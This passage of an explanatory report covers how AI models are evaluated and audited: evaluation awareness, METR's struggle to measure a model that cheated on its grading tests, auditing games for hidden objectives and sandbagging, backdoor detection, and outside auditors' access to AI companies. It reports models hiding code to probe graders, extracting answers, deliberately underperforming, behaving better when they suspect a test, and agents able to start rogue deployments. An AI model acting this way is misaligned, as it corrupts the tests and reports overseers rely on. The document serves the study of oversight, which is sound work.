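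The theorem doesn't rule out rival delivery firms predicting each other. The firms have some interests in common, and their agents may choose at random between nearly equal options instead of calculating exactly which is better. A firm that could read its rival's software would also have more information than the rival's past actions provide.

### Models that recognise a test

An AI model can react to an evaluation without being given a forecast. It may detect cues, such as an obviously invented company or a suspiciously convenient chance to misbehave, and recognize that it is probably being tested. This recognition is called evaluation awareness.

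Researchers can measure how well models recognize tests by asking them. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) had 12 models judge whether examples came from tests or real use, with tests drawn from 13 benchmarks. The models had AUROC scores above 0.75, meaning that, given a random test and a random case of real use, a model rated the test as more test-like over 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But a model that can distinguish tests from real use when asked may not do so unprompted.

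Another approach is to count how often a model mentions a test in its reasoning. This gives only a lower bound on how often the model recognises tests, because it may recognise one without mentioning it. Researchers can also train a probe, a simple formula applied to the network's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six open-weight models, and in all of them probes separated test prompts from ordinary prompts with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. A probe may partly detect differences in style or subject, and its success doesn't prove that the model uses the information.

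Companies' recent safety reports, called system cards, suggest that models are commonly aware of being tested. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being in a test significantly more often than earlier models did. It also reports that Claude Mythos 5 was aware of being tested at significant rates but did not always say so.

A model's awareness that it is being tested matters most if it changes the model's behaviour. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published a study of training intended to reduce covert actions, such as withholding important information from a user. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4% for OpenAI's o3 model and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. However, the models' reasoning often included statements that they might be in a test. The researchers altered this reasoning and found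 that awareness of a test reduced covert actions and that its absence increased them. Some of the reduction may therefore not carry over to real use.

This possibility limits what a developer can learn from good results. Suppose a developer believes there is an 80% chance that a model is sound, a 15% chance that it has a fault the tests will reveal, and a 5% chance that it has a fault that appears only outside tests. If the model passes, the chance that it is sound rises to 80/85, or about 94%. But the chance of a hidden fault also rises, from 5% to about 5.9%, and more tests of the same kind can't reduce it. The tests are still worth running because they can rule out the more likely fault.

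### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). This is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

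METR detected more cheating in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software. The model sometimes hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests that would grade its work. In another task, it extracted source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate depended heavily on how METR scored these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
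|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it considers none of these figures a robust measurement. A run where the model cheated doesn't show whether it could have done the task honestly. Excluding those runs left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. More runs might narrow the intervals, but they wouldn't show how cheating should be scored. METR also believes the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

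METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. It relied partly on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. When one test is unreliable, evaluators may therefore still be able to reach a rough conclusion from other evidence.

METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's visible faults partly reassuring, because they suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch more dangerous tendencies. METR would worry more if a future model showed far fewer faults, since that model might have learned to evade detection. When GPT-5.6 Sol tried to game one of Apollo's tests for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly), it was completely wrong about what the test measured about 70% of the time, according to Forkast.

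### Remedies that researchers have measured

Anthropic has tried suppressing a model's awareness of being tested with a method called steering. Its researchers compare a network's internal activity on pairs of texts, such as one that describes a scenario as fictional and one that describes it as real, and use the difference to adjust the activity while the model takes a test. *Tim Hua's Shortform* reports that steering made Claude Sonnet 4.5 mention being in a test less often.

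Suppressing Claude Opus 4.6's awareness of being tested modestly increased its cooperation with misuse and harmful instructions, but had limited effects on its other behaviour. Anthropic offered two explanations, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*. The model may behave somewhat worse in real use than in tests. Alternatively, suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case that suspicion would also help in real use.

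*Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a similar pattern. Even with steering, Mythos Preview misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 did without it. Steering had a slightly larger effect on deception in Claude Opus 4.7, but Anthropic still called the effect modest. These results are evidence against the idea that the models behave well mostly because they think they are being tested. But steering seems to have affected the awareness that Opus 4.6 did not mention much less than the awareness it did, so the experiments may understate how much awareness matters.

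Developers can instead make tests harder to recognise by taking them from real use, as OpenAI does when it simulates a release with past conversations. Those simulations reproduced the rates of common faults fairly well but could easily miss rare ones.

When a model cheats, evaluators can close the loophole and rerun the task to see whether the model can solve it honestly. Anthropic did this after an improved check flagged 11 unintended solutions by a group of Claude Opus 4.6 agents on BrowseComp, a test of web research. With the leaked answers blocked, the agents still solved 8 of the 11 problems, and their overall score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. Reruns are much harder when cheating is common, because evaluators must find every loophole and the model may discover new ones.

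The delivery firm could also check a random sample of its agent's real deliveries afterwards, so that there is no separate test for the agent to recognise. If the agent behaved well because any delivery might be checked, the firm would still get the behaviour it wanted. But the firm would discover that a medicine was late only after the patient had waited for it.

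## What auditors learn from outputs and from internal access

The delivery firm can check its own agent's work at any time, but an outside auditor sees only what the firm shows her. Suppose an association of pharmacies hires her to find out whether the agent treats villages and towns alike. The firm could let her submit invented orders and read the replies. It could also let her examine the model's weights, or the data and documents from its training. She would learn different things from each kind of access, and in recent experiments auditors with more access didn't always find more.

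### Kinds of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) takes the first three categories below from software testing and adds the fourth. Activations are the numbers that a network's units produce while processing an input.

| Access | What the auditor can do | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs, including ones meant to make the system fail, and observe outputs | What untried inputs would do, and which component produced an output |
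| Grey-box | Also see some internal numbers, such as the probability of each possible next word | Most of how the model reached its output |
| White-box | Also inspect the weights and activations, and fine-tune the model | What the developers trained it on, and why |
| Outside-the-box | Read training data, code, documents and the developer's own test results | How the finished model behaves, unless the auditor can also run it |

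Black-box testing can reveal failures but can't rule them out, because nobody can try every input. It also doesn't show which part of the system produced a result. If every reply is polite, the auditor can't tell whether the model generates only polite replies or a filter removes the insults. The difference would matter if someone stole the model and ran it without the filter. Casper and colleagues add that developers who know the test questions can correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault.

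White-box access makes the search for failures more efficient. An auditor with the weights can use the calculation that adjusts weights in training to find which small change to the input would do most to produce a bad answer. This is harder with text than with images, since a word can't change by a tiny amount. Even so, researchers used an open-weight model to develop several of the most effective early attacks on GPT-4.

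The auditor can also fine-tune the model. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but fine-tuning on a small number of new examples can undo much of that training. Fine-tuning therefore helps her estimate what the model could do for someone who removed its safeguards.

Casper and colleagues use political flattery to illustrate what access to a model's activations might add to an audit. An auditor who suspects that a model adjusts its answers to the user's politics can compare its answers to conservative and liberal users, but only in the conversations she tries. She would have stronger evidence that it treats them alike if no classifier could identify a user's politics from the model's activations. In practice she can try only some classifiers, so if they all fail, the information could still be there.

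Some faults are easier to find in the training data than in the model. Researchers who searched widely used datasets found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked. An auditor who knows what the developer has already tested can also focus on what it has not tested.

Developers object that giving auditors wider access could lead to leaks of their models. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors work on the company's premises, or run their analyses on its servers through an interface that never releases the weights. The company's contract with the auditor determines whether it allows either arrangement.

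### The case for testing outputs first

Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that auditors need black-box access before anything else. The same training data can produce many different models, depending on how the developer uses it, and so can the same training procedure or the same network layout with different weights. Only tests of the finished model provide evidence about the system people will use.

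For example, around 2017, one of the objectives behind Facebook's news feed ranking gave emoji reactions five times as much weight as likes. The company's data scientists later found that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An auditor who read the training procedure could have questioned the weighting, but would have needed the system's outputs to see its effect on people's feeds.

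Black-box tests also reveal few trade secrets, and an auditor can reuse them after the developer changes the network's design. She can use them to try situations that haven't yet occurred, which Cen and Alur compare to crash-testing a car. An auditor with the weights can also inspect every part of the network.

The two papers' positions are closer than their titles imply. Cen and Alur accept that black-box tests can't show what developers intended or whether they followed good practice, and that some audits need more access. But they think auditors often don't need access to the whole training process, because an audit that has to work for many systems can't be tailored to each one.

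One proposal for deciding how much more access an audit needs is to treat the audit as a statistical test with a burden of proof. Suppose a rule allows at most 1% of medicines to arrive late, and all of the auditor's 100 test orders arrive on time. If the law presumes that the firm complies, the firm passes, because the auditor found no late deliveries. If the firm must prove compliance with 95% confidence, it fails, because by the rule of three it would need about 300 test orders, all on time. The regulator therefore has to choose the presumption before anyone can judge whether the evidence is sufficient.

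Cen and Alur overstate the reliability of black-box audits when they call the results "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice. A model that detects the test may behave differently afterwards, and the owner may replace the model.

### An audit that the owner can undo

*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) studies an owner who does this. The auditor wants to measure demographic parity, the difference between two groups in how often they receive a favourable decision. She chooses her questions one at a time, and the owner gives her the model's true answers. Afterwards the owner may switch to any other model of the same type that gives the same answers to those questions, since she could catch a changed answer by asking again.

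Suppose the agent decides which of 20 pharmacies get a same-day slot. Ten are in villages and ten in town. The auditor asks about two in each group and finds that one of each two gets a slot, so she sees no difference between the groups. The firm then changes its model to give slots to the other eight village pharmacies and to none of the other eight in town. Now 90% of village pharmacies get slots and 10% of those in town do, a difference of 0.8. The firm could equally have favoured the town, for a difference of −0.8. The auditor's four answers would be the same in both cases, so the difference could lie anywhere in a range 1.6 wide.

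If the model can fit any set of answers, Godinot and colleagues prove that the width of this range is always

2 − (*f*₁ + *f*₂),

where *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the fractions of the two groups that the auditor asked about.

| Pharmacies asked about in each group of ten | Width of the range |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 1.0 |
| 9 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 0 |

The formula depends on how many pharmacies she asks about in each group, but not on which ones. A model that can fit any answers may treat two neighbouring pharmacies in opposite ways, so an answer about one gives her no information about the other. She can therefore do no better by choosing her questions carefully than by picking the same number from each group at random.

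The auditor could do much better if she knew the model was simple. For example, if the firm had to serve every pharmacy within some fixed distance of its depot and no others, she could work out all 20 answers with five questions, since each could halve the remaining possibilities.

Real models fall between these extremes. Godinot and colleagues first calculated the range for a toy model that memorises a limited number of answers and outputs "no" for every other input. With 1,000 possible inputs and a model that could memorise 500 answers, even the best choice of 300 questions barely reduced the width of the range to 1. When the model could memorise more than 700 answers and the auditor could ask 100 questions, the best choice of questions was no better than a random one.

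They then trained four kinds of ordinary model, with 500 settings in all, on data about students' exam results, criminal reoffending and income. The auditor saw a random 10% of the data each time. On the two larger datasets, simple linear models left little room for manipulation. Flexible models based on decision trees left far more, close to the maximum on the exam and income data. The effect was smaller on the reoffending data, where none of the models could fit arbitrary answers well. On all three datasets, owners of more flexible models could change more after the audit.

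The theorem covers yes-or-no decisions on a fixed list of inputs, and the experiments didn't include language models. The theorem also describes what an owner could do rather than what owners usually do. A firm that refused half its customers to deceive an auditor would lose their business. But Godinot and colleagues prove a related limit for models with limited flexibility, provided they can match any modest set of recorded answers and still separate the two groups fairly accurately everywhere else.

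They conclude that regulators should have more than black-box access. Even modest additional access could help with this problem. If the auditor could record a digital fingerprint of the weights and later check it against the model in use, the firm couldn't replace the model unnoticed. But the firm would then need a new audit after every update, and the fingerprint wouldn't show whether the model had been fair to begin with.

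### Auditing games

Researchers run auditing games to test whether auditors can discover what a developer or a model conceals. One team trains a model to have a hidden behaviour, and another team tries to find it. The organisers know what the behaviour is, so they can score the auditors.

In a 2025 auditing game, Samuel Marks and colleagues asked four teams with different access to find a model's hidden objective. The researchers had trained the model to seek high scores from the system that rates answers during training. Three teams found the objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026). One available tool was the sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features that a person can often name, such as flattery or tax law. The game showed that auditors can find a hidden objective. But it gives little idea of how often they would succeed, because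 it used only one model and four teams, and no team had to assess a model without a hidden objective.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a later game, run by the UK AI Security Institute and its partners, that included innocent models. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to identify the sandbaggers, which did badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. Two of the models were sandbaggers, and the other three performed as well as they could. To confuse the blue team, the red team could also give any of the models odd habits, such as constant double negatives.

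In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and apply probes to the models' activations. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagging model and wrongly flagging all three that weren't sandbagging. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune the models. It classified two correctly, still fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each model.

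The blue team's black-box methods failed mainly because the red team had trained the sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model, so their mistakes looked genuine. Probes did better, correctly indicating deception in one sandbagger on many of the tests. But the double negatives caused false alarms, and the blue team found it hard to know when to trust the results.

Fine-tuning was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Training on a single correct answer from a test restored the sandbagging models' full performance on that test. But it sometimes improved the other models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. An evaluator who only needs to know what a model can do could therefore fine-tune it before testing it, without determining whether it had been sandbagging. The correct answer would have to come from the same test, because examples from other tests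 didn't work.

Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to restore than models that sandbag in pursuit of a goal. They also had only one blue team and ten models, five of them from a practice game, so their results don't provide reliable error rates.

### AuditBench

Auditing games with human players are slow, and nobody can play the same one twice without knowing the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human auditors with an AI agent and gave it 56 models to investigate. The models cover 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations, flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. The researchers instilled each behaviour in two ways, with conversations that demonstrated it or with invented documents that described it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

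The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. It then submitted ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Type | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Text completion with a helper model | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | Black-box | 53.2% |
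| Prefilling with a helper model | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Results from Petri, an automated testing program | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

The three best tools take the model out of its usual role as an assistant. The model continues a piece of raw text (text completion), writes what the user might say next, or continues an answer that the auditor has begun (prefilling). A model that has learned to conceal something as an assistant may still reveal it in these settings. None of these tools requires access to the weights, but an auditor needs more control over the input than an ordinary chat window allows.

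The three methods did better than ordinary chat only with the helper model, which wrote many varied prompts for the tool. In two-thirds of the runs where text completion alone was available, the agent never used it.

The white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing it. On models with the stronger training, the tools' net effect was slightly negative.

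White-box tools were very useful in some cases. One model was sceptical about AI regulation, but only when users discussed specific laws. In one version of this model, the auditing agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs by chat alone, in 8 with a sparse autoencoder and in 14 with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It found the behaviour in 15 runs by prefilling with a helper. Another model gave only positive feedback to people from Anthropic. No white-box tool helped the agent find this, but when the model wrote users' messages, it invented users who worked at Anthropic, which led the agent to the answer.

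A tool could also produce good evidence that the agent failed to use, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that recognised the test cases. The sparse autoencoder found features related to the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about coding. Other tools distracted the agent. For example, models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent investigated those instead. More capable agents may make better use of the same tools.

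The success rates are also somewhat generous. A real auditor with ten guesses would still have to find out which was right. Every model in the benchmark has a hidden behaviour, so the results don't show how often the agent would report one in a model that has none.

### Implanted and natural behaviours

Results in AuditBench depended heavily on how the models were trained. Averaged across all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. Nobody knows which group, if either, resembles a model whose unwanted behaviour arose by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that fine-tuning on one narrow behaviour changes a small and fairly readable part of a network, while a fault that arises naturally may be spread more widely.

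In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the training method affects whether a model's quirks can be detected. They gave small models one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that each quirk appeared about equally often with every method, and then tried to detect the quirks with four white-box techniques.

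The results varied greatly between models with the same quirk. One of the seven methods mixed the quirk into a stage of the model's original training, which is closer to how a natural fault might arise. This often made the quirk harder to detect than the usual practice of adding it afterwards. Quirks were generally harder still to detect in models that had learned them by imitating another model's answers. These models had only about a billion parameters, so the size of the effect may differ in larger ones. But a tool's success on one set of implanted behaviours is weak evidence of how it would do on others.

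*How to train your model organism* (2026) reports a related result for models trained on medical questions, where measures of a model's realism correlated with how easily researchers could audit it. The paper doesn't establish that realism caused the difference.

Some methods also assume that the auditor knows roughly what to look for. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) proposes detecting a hidden behaviour from how a model responds to further training. The auditor needs examples of the behaviour but doesn't need to know what triggers it. Nobody has yet measured how often the method misses a behaviour or raises a false alarm.

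### Behaviours designed to escape detection

Cryptographic results, including 2022 work by Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues, show that, under standard assumptions about which problems are hard to compute, a model can have hidden behaviours that no efficient test can detect. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), Lamerton and Roger found that black-box methods detected almost nothing when auditors didn't know whom a model secretly favoured. Inspecting the training data did flag harmful examples, though in very small samples.

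*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that the cryptographic results don't extend to one common kind of attack. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when an input meets a secret condition. In the attacks Kaneko considers, the model learns the condition only from training labels that distinguish inputs that meet it from inputs that don't.

Suppose an attacker can teach the model the condition with 1,000 labelled examples. A defender with 1,000 such examples could then train a model to recognise the condition in the same way. If the condition is too hard to learn from examples, both will fail. The attacker therefore can't install a condition that works reliably but that a defender with the same number of examples couldn't train a model to recognise. Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters fit this conclusion.

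The proof concerns reconstructing a condition from examples of it. An auditor who doesn't suspect a backdoor has no such examples, and she can't use the proof to discover that the backdoor exists. The proof also doesn't cover someone who can alter the weights directly or control the randomness used in training. It is therefore more reassuring for a developer who fears contaminated data than for an auditor who distrusts the developer.

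### What interpretability adds now

Interpretability is the study of what a network's internal activity means. If it worked well enough, an auditor could find a fault without guessing which input would reveal it. Most tests of whether it helps auditors have used implanted behaviours, but *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested it on behaviours that nobody intended the models to develop.

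Researchers collected odd responses to real users' prompts, then edited the prompts to find the causes. For example, Google's Gemma-3-27B model misread a short program that picks a random number. Given the values 10 and 2, the program returns a number from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts. The program called these values "max" and "min", which apparently misled the model. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the error occurred only once in 30 attempts.

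Karvonen and colleagues then gave an AI agent the original conversation and asked it to predict whether an edit would change the behaviour. Some agents could also use one of three tools that read the model's activations: a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle, or a system that describes activations in ordinary language. None of the tools improved the predictions. This held for two target models and for predictors from three companies, and further tuning of the prompts and settings didn't change it.

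The agents used the tools' output, which sometimes helped and sometimes misled them. The tools usually picked up both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, without connecting them. For edits that changed the behaviour, the descriptions in ordinary language explicitly stated the cause only 0.6% of the time.

This is the best evidence so far on natural behaviours, but it tests something narrower than an audit. The agent could already see the odd response and only had to predict the effect of an edit, so the same tools might still help find a behaviour nobody has noticed. The researchers excluded steering and other methods that change activations instead of only reading them.

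The case for white-box access currently rests more on fine-tuning models and searching for harmful inputs than on reading activations. Fine-tuning was the blue team's most effective method in the sandbagging game, and auditors with the weights can search for harmful inputs much more efficiently. Tools that read activations mainly help auditors decide what to test next, as the sparse autoencoder did with AI regulation. When an auditor already has a specific suspicion, editing the input is often a more direct way to check it. Karvonen and colleagues put the cost of a complete investigation at one or two dollars.

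The pharmacies' auditor could do the same with the routing agent. She might take 30 village orders, change only the address to one in town at the same distance from the depot, and count how many more get a same-day slot. If many more did, she would have good evidence that the agent treats villages differently, even without seeing its weights.

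## The terms on which outside auditors enter AI companies

The pharmacies' auditor can test the routing agent only because the delivery firm lets her submit orders. If the firm also lets her interview staff and read its records, she can reach stronger conclusions, but it may then want to choose whom she interviews and see her report before the pharmacies do. AI companies negotiate similar terms with the organisations that assess them.

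### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues sort audits of AI companies into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), based on how confident the auditor can be in the conclusions. The costs below are their very uncertain estimates.

| Level | Length | Main evidence | What the audit could miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, and a few internal documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
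| AAL-2 | Months | Grey-box access, samples of training records, decision records, staff interviews | Problems outside the samples, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | White-box access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine any decision | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself, tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
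| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1 the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of queries produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2 the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence, for example by repeating some of the company's own tests, but still assumes that the company isn't lying. An AAL-3 auditor could state that the company had done no undisclosed training run above a certain size. AAL-4 is based partly on how arms-control treaties are verified, and its conclusions should hold even if the company is determined to cheat.

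The levels also differ in how long a finding stays valid. An AAL-1 finding goes out of date quickly. At AAL-2 the auditor at least confirms that the model examined is the one in use, and at AAL-3 a certificate lapses automatically when something important changes. Brundage and colleagues would recheck slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year, check training runs and releases as they happen, and continuously monitor the behaviour of deployed systems.

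In January 2026 they recommended AAL-1 for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought AAL-2 could be reached by mid-2026, and AAL-3 possibly by early 2027 if companies and funders soon invested heavily in it.

### METR's pilot with four companies

The following month METR began a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR wanted to know whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a rogue deployment, meaning a set of agents that runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

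Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts). The companies also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast the work was progressing. METR combined this with its own tests and published research, then wrote a private report for each company. After the companies decided which non-public facts it could disclose, METR wrote a public report on all four companies.

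METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not make them highly robust against attempts to stop them. It expected their robustness to increase substantially within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

The companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR considered an improvement on earlier agreements. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. But METR also made concessions to get them to take part:

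- Any company could leave without public notice until it had approved the use of its non-public information.
- Companies could redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned this only when it judged the redactions highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.
- METR avoided inviting obvious comparisons between the companies, and left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

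If companies can silently withdraw from an audit scheme, its published reports can be misleading as a group even when each one is accurate. Suppose 100 companies join, 20 of them have a serious fault, and 10 of those 20 leave when the auditor finds it. The published reports then cover 90 companies, 10 of which have the fault. Readers who don't know about the departures will think the fault affects about 11% of companies, when it affects 20%.

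METR stands by its conclusions and says it redacted nothing important to them, apart from the exceptions it marked. Readers have to trust METR's judgement about what was important. The pilot was broader than an AAL-1 audit because it covered whole companies, but it lasted only a month and relied heavily on what the companies reported about themselves.

### The September pledges

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access to internal material. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing a finished model shortly before its release isn't enough. Some of the worst risks may arise earlier, while the company is using the model internally. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, for example on whether its monitors cover every use of the model. The model may also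 recognise that it is being tested.

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to give embedded evaluators access comparable to an employee's. They would observe training, speak with staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, similarly promised "employee-like access". The pledges came after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July.

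Anthropic chose the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. In an open letter, evaluators argue that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Brundage and colleagues likewise want auditors to keep audits strictly separate from consulting, because an auditor who hopes for future contracts has a reason to be lenient even when the fee doesn't depend on the result. At AAL-3, they would require someone other than the audited company to pay for the audit.

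Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funds. This would remove financial pressure from the company, but other pressures would remain. METR took no payment for its recent assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. Unpaid assessors also depend on the company for future access, and METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with companies influenced the design of its pilot.

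### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to the announcement, quoted on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog thezvi, OpenAI offers them model checkpoints (saved versions from different stages of training), source code, data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff, depending on what each assessment needs. The announcement and Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) show that the terms differ considerably.

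| Assessor | Subject | Fee from OpenAI | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions | Yes | Only agreed models, periods and questions |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | No | One training run, with a second assessment still under discussion |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | No | Six weeks, and no published results on internal-only models |
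| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs, using interpretability | Yes | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

METR may set its own priorities within the chosen run. OpenAI acknowledged that this scope was narrower than the broad survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed. METR could still find a fault that OpenAI's monitors had missed, but finding none would not show that other runs were free of faults.

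What an audit can show also depends on who chooses what the auditor examines. Suppose the delivery firm has ten depots and breaks the nine-hour rule at one of them. An auditor who picks three depots at random has a 30% chance of including the bad one. If the firm picks the three, the chance may be zero, and the auditor can't draw any conclusion about the other seven.

The agreements give assessors much less than most people would understand by employee-level access. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale. Apollo may hold substantive conversations only with employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo's researchers, the researchers must involve OpenAI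 first. Von Arx considers interviews important because employees can point out what outsiders have missed.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and will decide on each request for more access, but Transluce may publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. Transluce plans a more complete assessment in early 2027.

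OpenAI replies that there are no standards for embedded assessments yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Employee-level access is also an imprecise standard, because a company's employees don't all have access to the same things. But an employee can usually follow an unexpected lead by asking a colleague, which an assessor with a fixed list of questions and contacts often can't do. Mowshowitz adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

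### What Apollo can conclude

Narrow access may be enough for a narrow claim. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators should try to verify or falsify specific safety claims by the developer. In the OpenAI pilot, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes, six people will spend four months on the possibility that models subvert the measures meant to align or control them or their successors. OpenAI lists four claims for Apollo to assess:

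- Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
- Strong tests and deliberate attempts to provoke subversion do not produce it.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.

These claims are broad. The claim about internal use, for example, covers every task staff have given the models. If Apollo checked 30,000 tasks at random and found no subversion, a rate of one in 10,000 would still be plausible under the rule of three. If it could check only one model over a few weeks, it would learn little about the rest. The claim about training is similarly hard to check, because a later stage could reward behaviour that an earlier stage didn't.

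UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo may examine relevant code and datasets, query intermediate checkpoints, and read results from reinforcement learning, including rewards and available reasoning. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or exposes intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold data merely because they are unfavourable.

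In early December, while they were still negotiating, Apollo and OpenAI disagreed publicly about the scope of Apollo's assignment. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI was treating it as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports Chen as saying that the assessors have access to the company's largest reinforcement-learning run to date, transcripts, monitors and staff, and that Apollo can ask for more. Neither side has publicly named a specific request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders can't tell exactly what is missing.

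Nightingale's researchers expect that Apollo will probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion. Readers would still learn that OpenAI's claims remain unconfirmed, provided Apollo explains why. Evaluators sometimes decline to give a verdict, as Apollo did with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, according to its *Scheming research* page. When a company refuses access without an adequate reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditing standards allow, with a fair procedure for settling disagreements.

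### The dispute over publication

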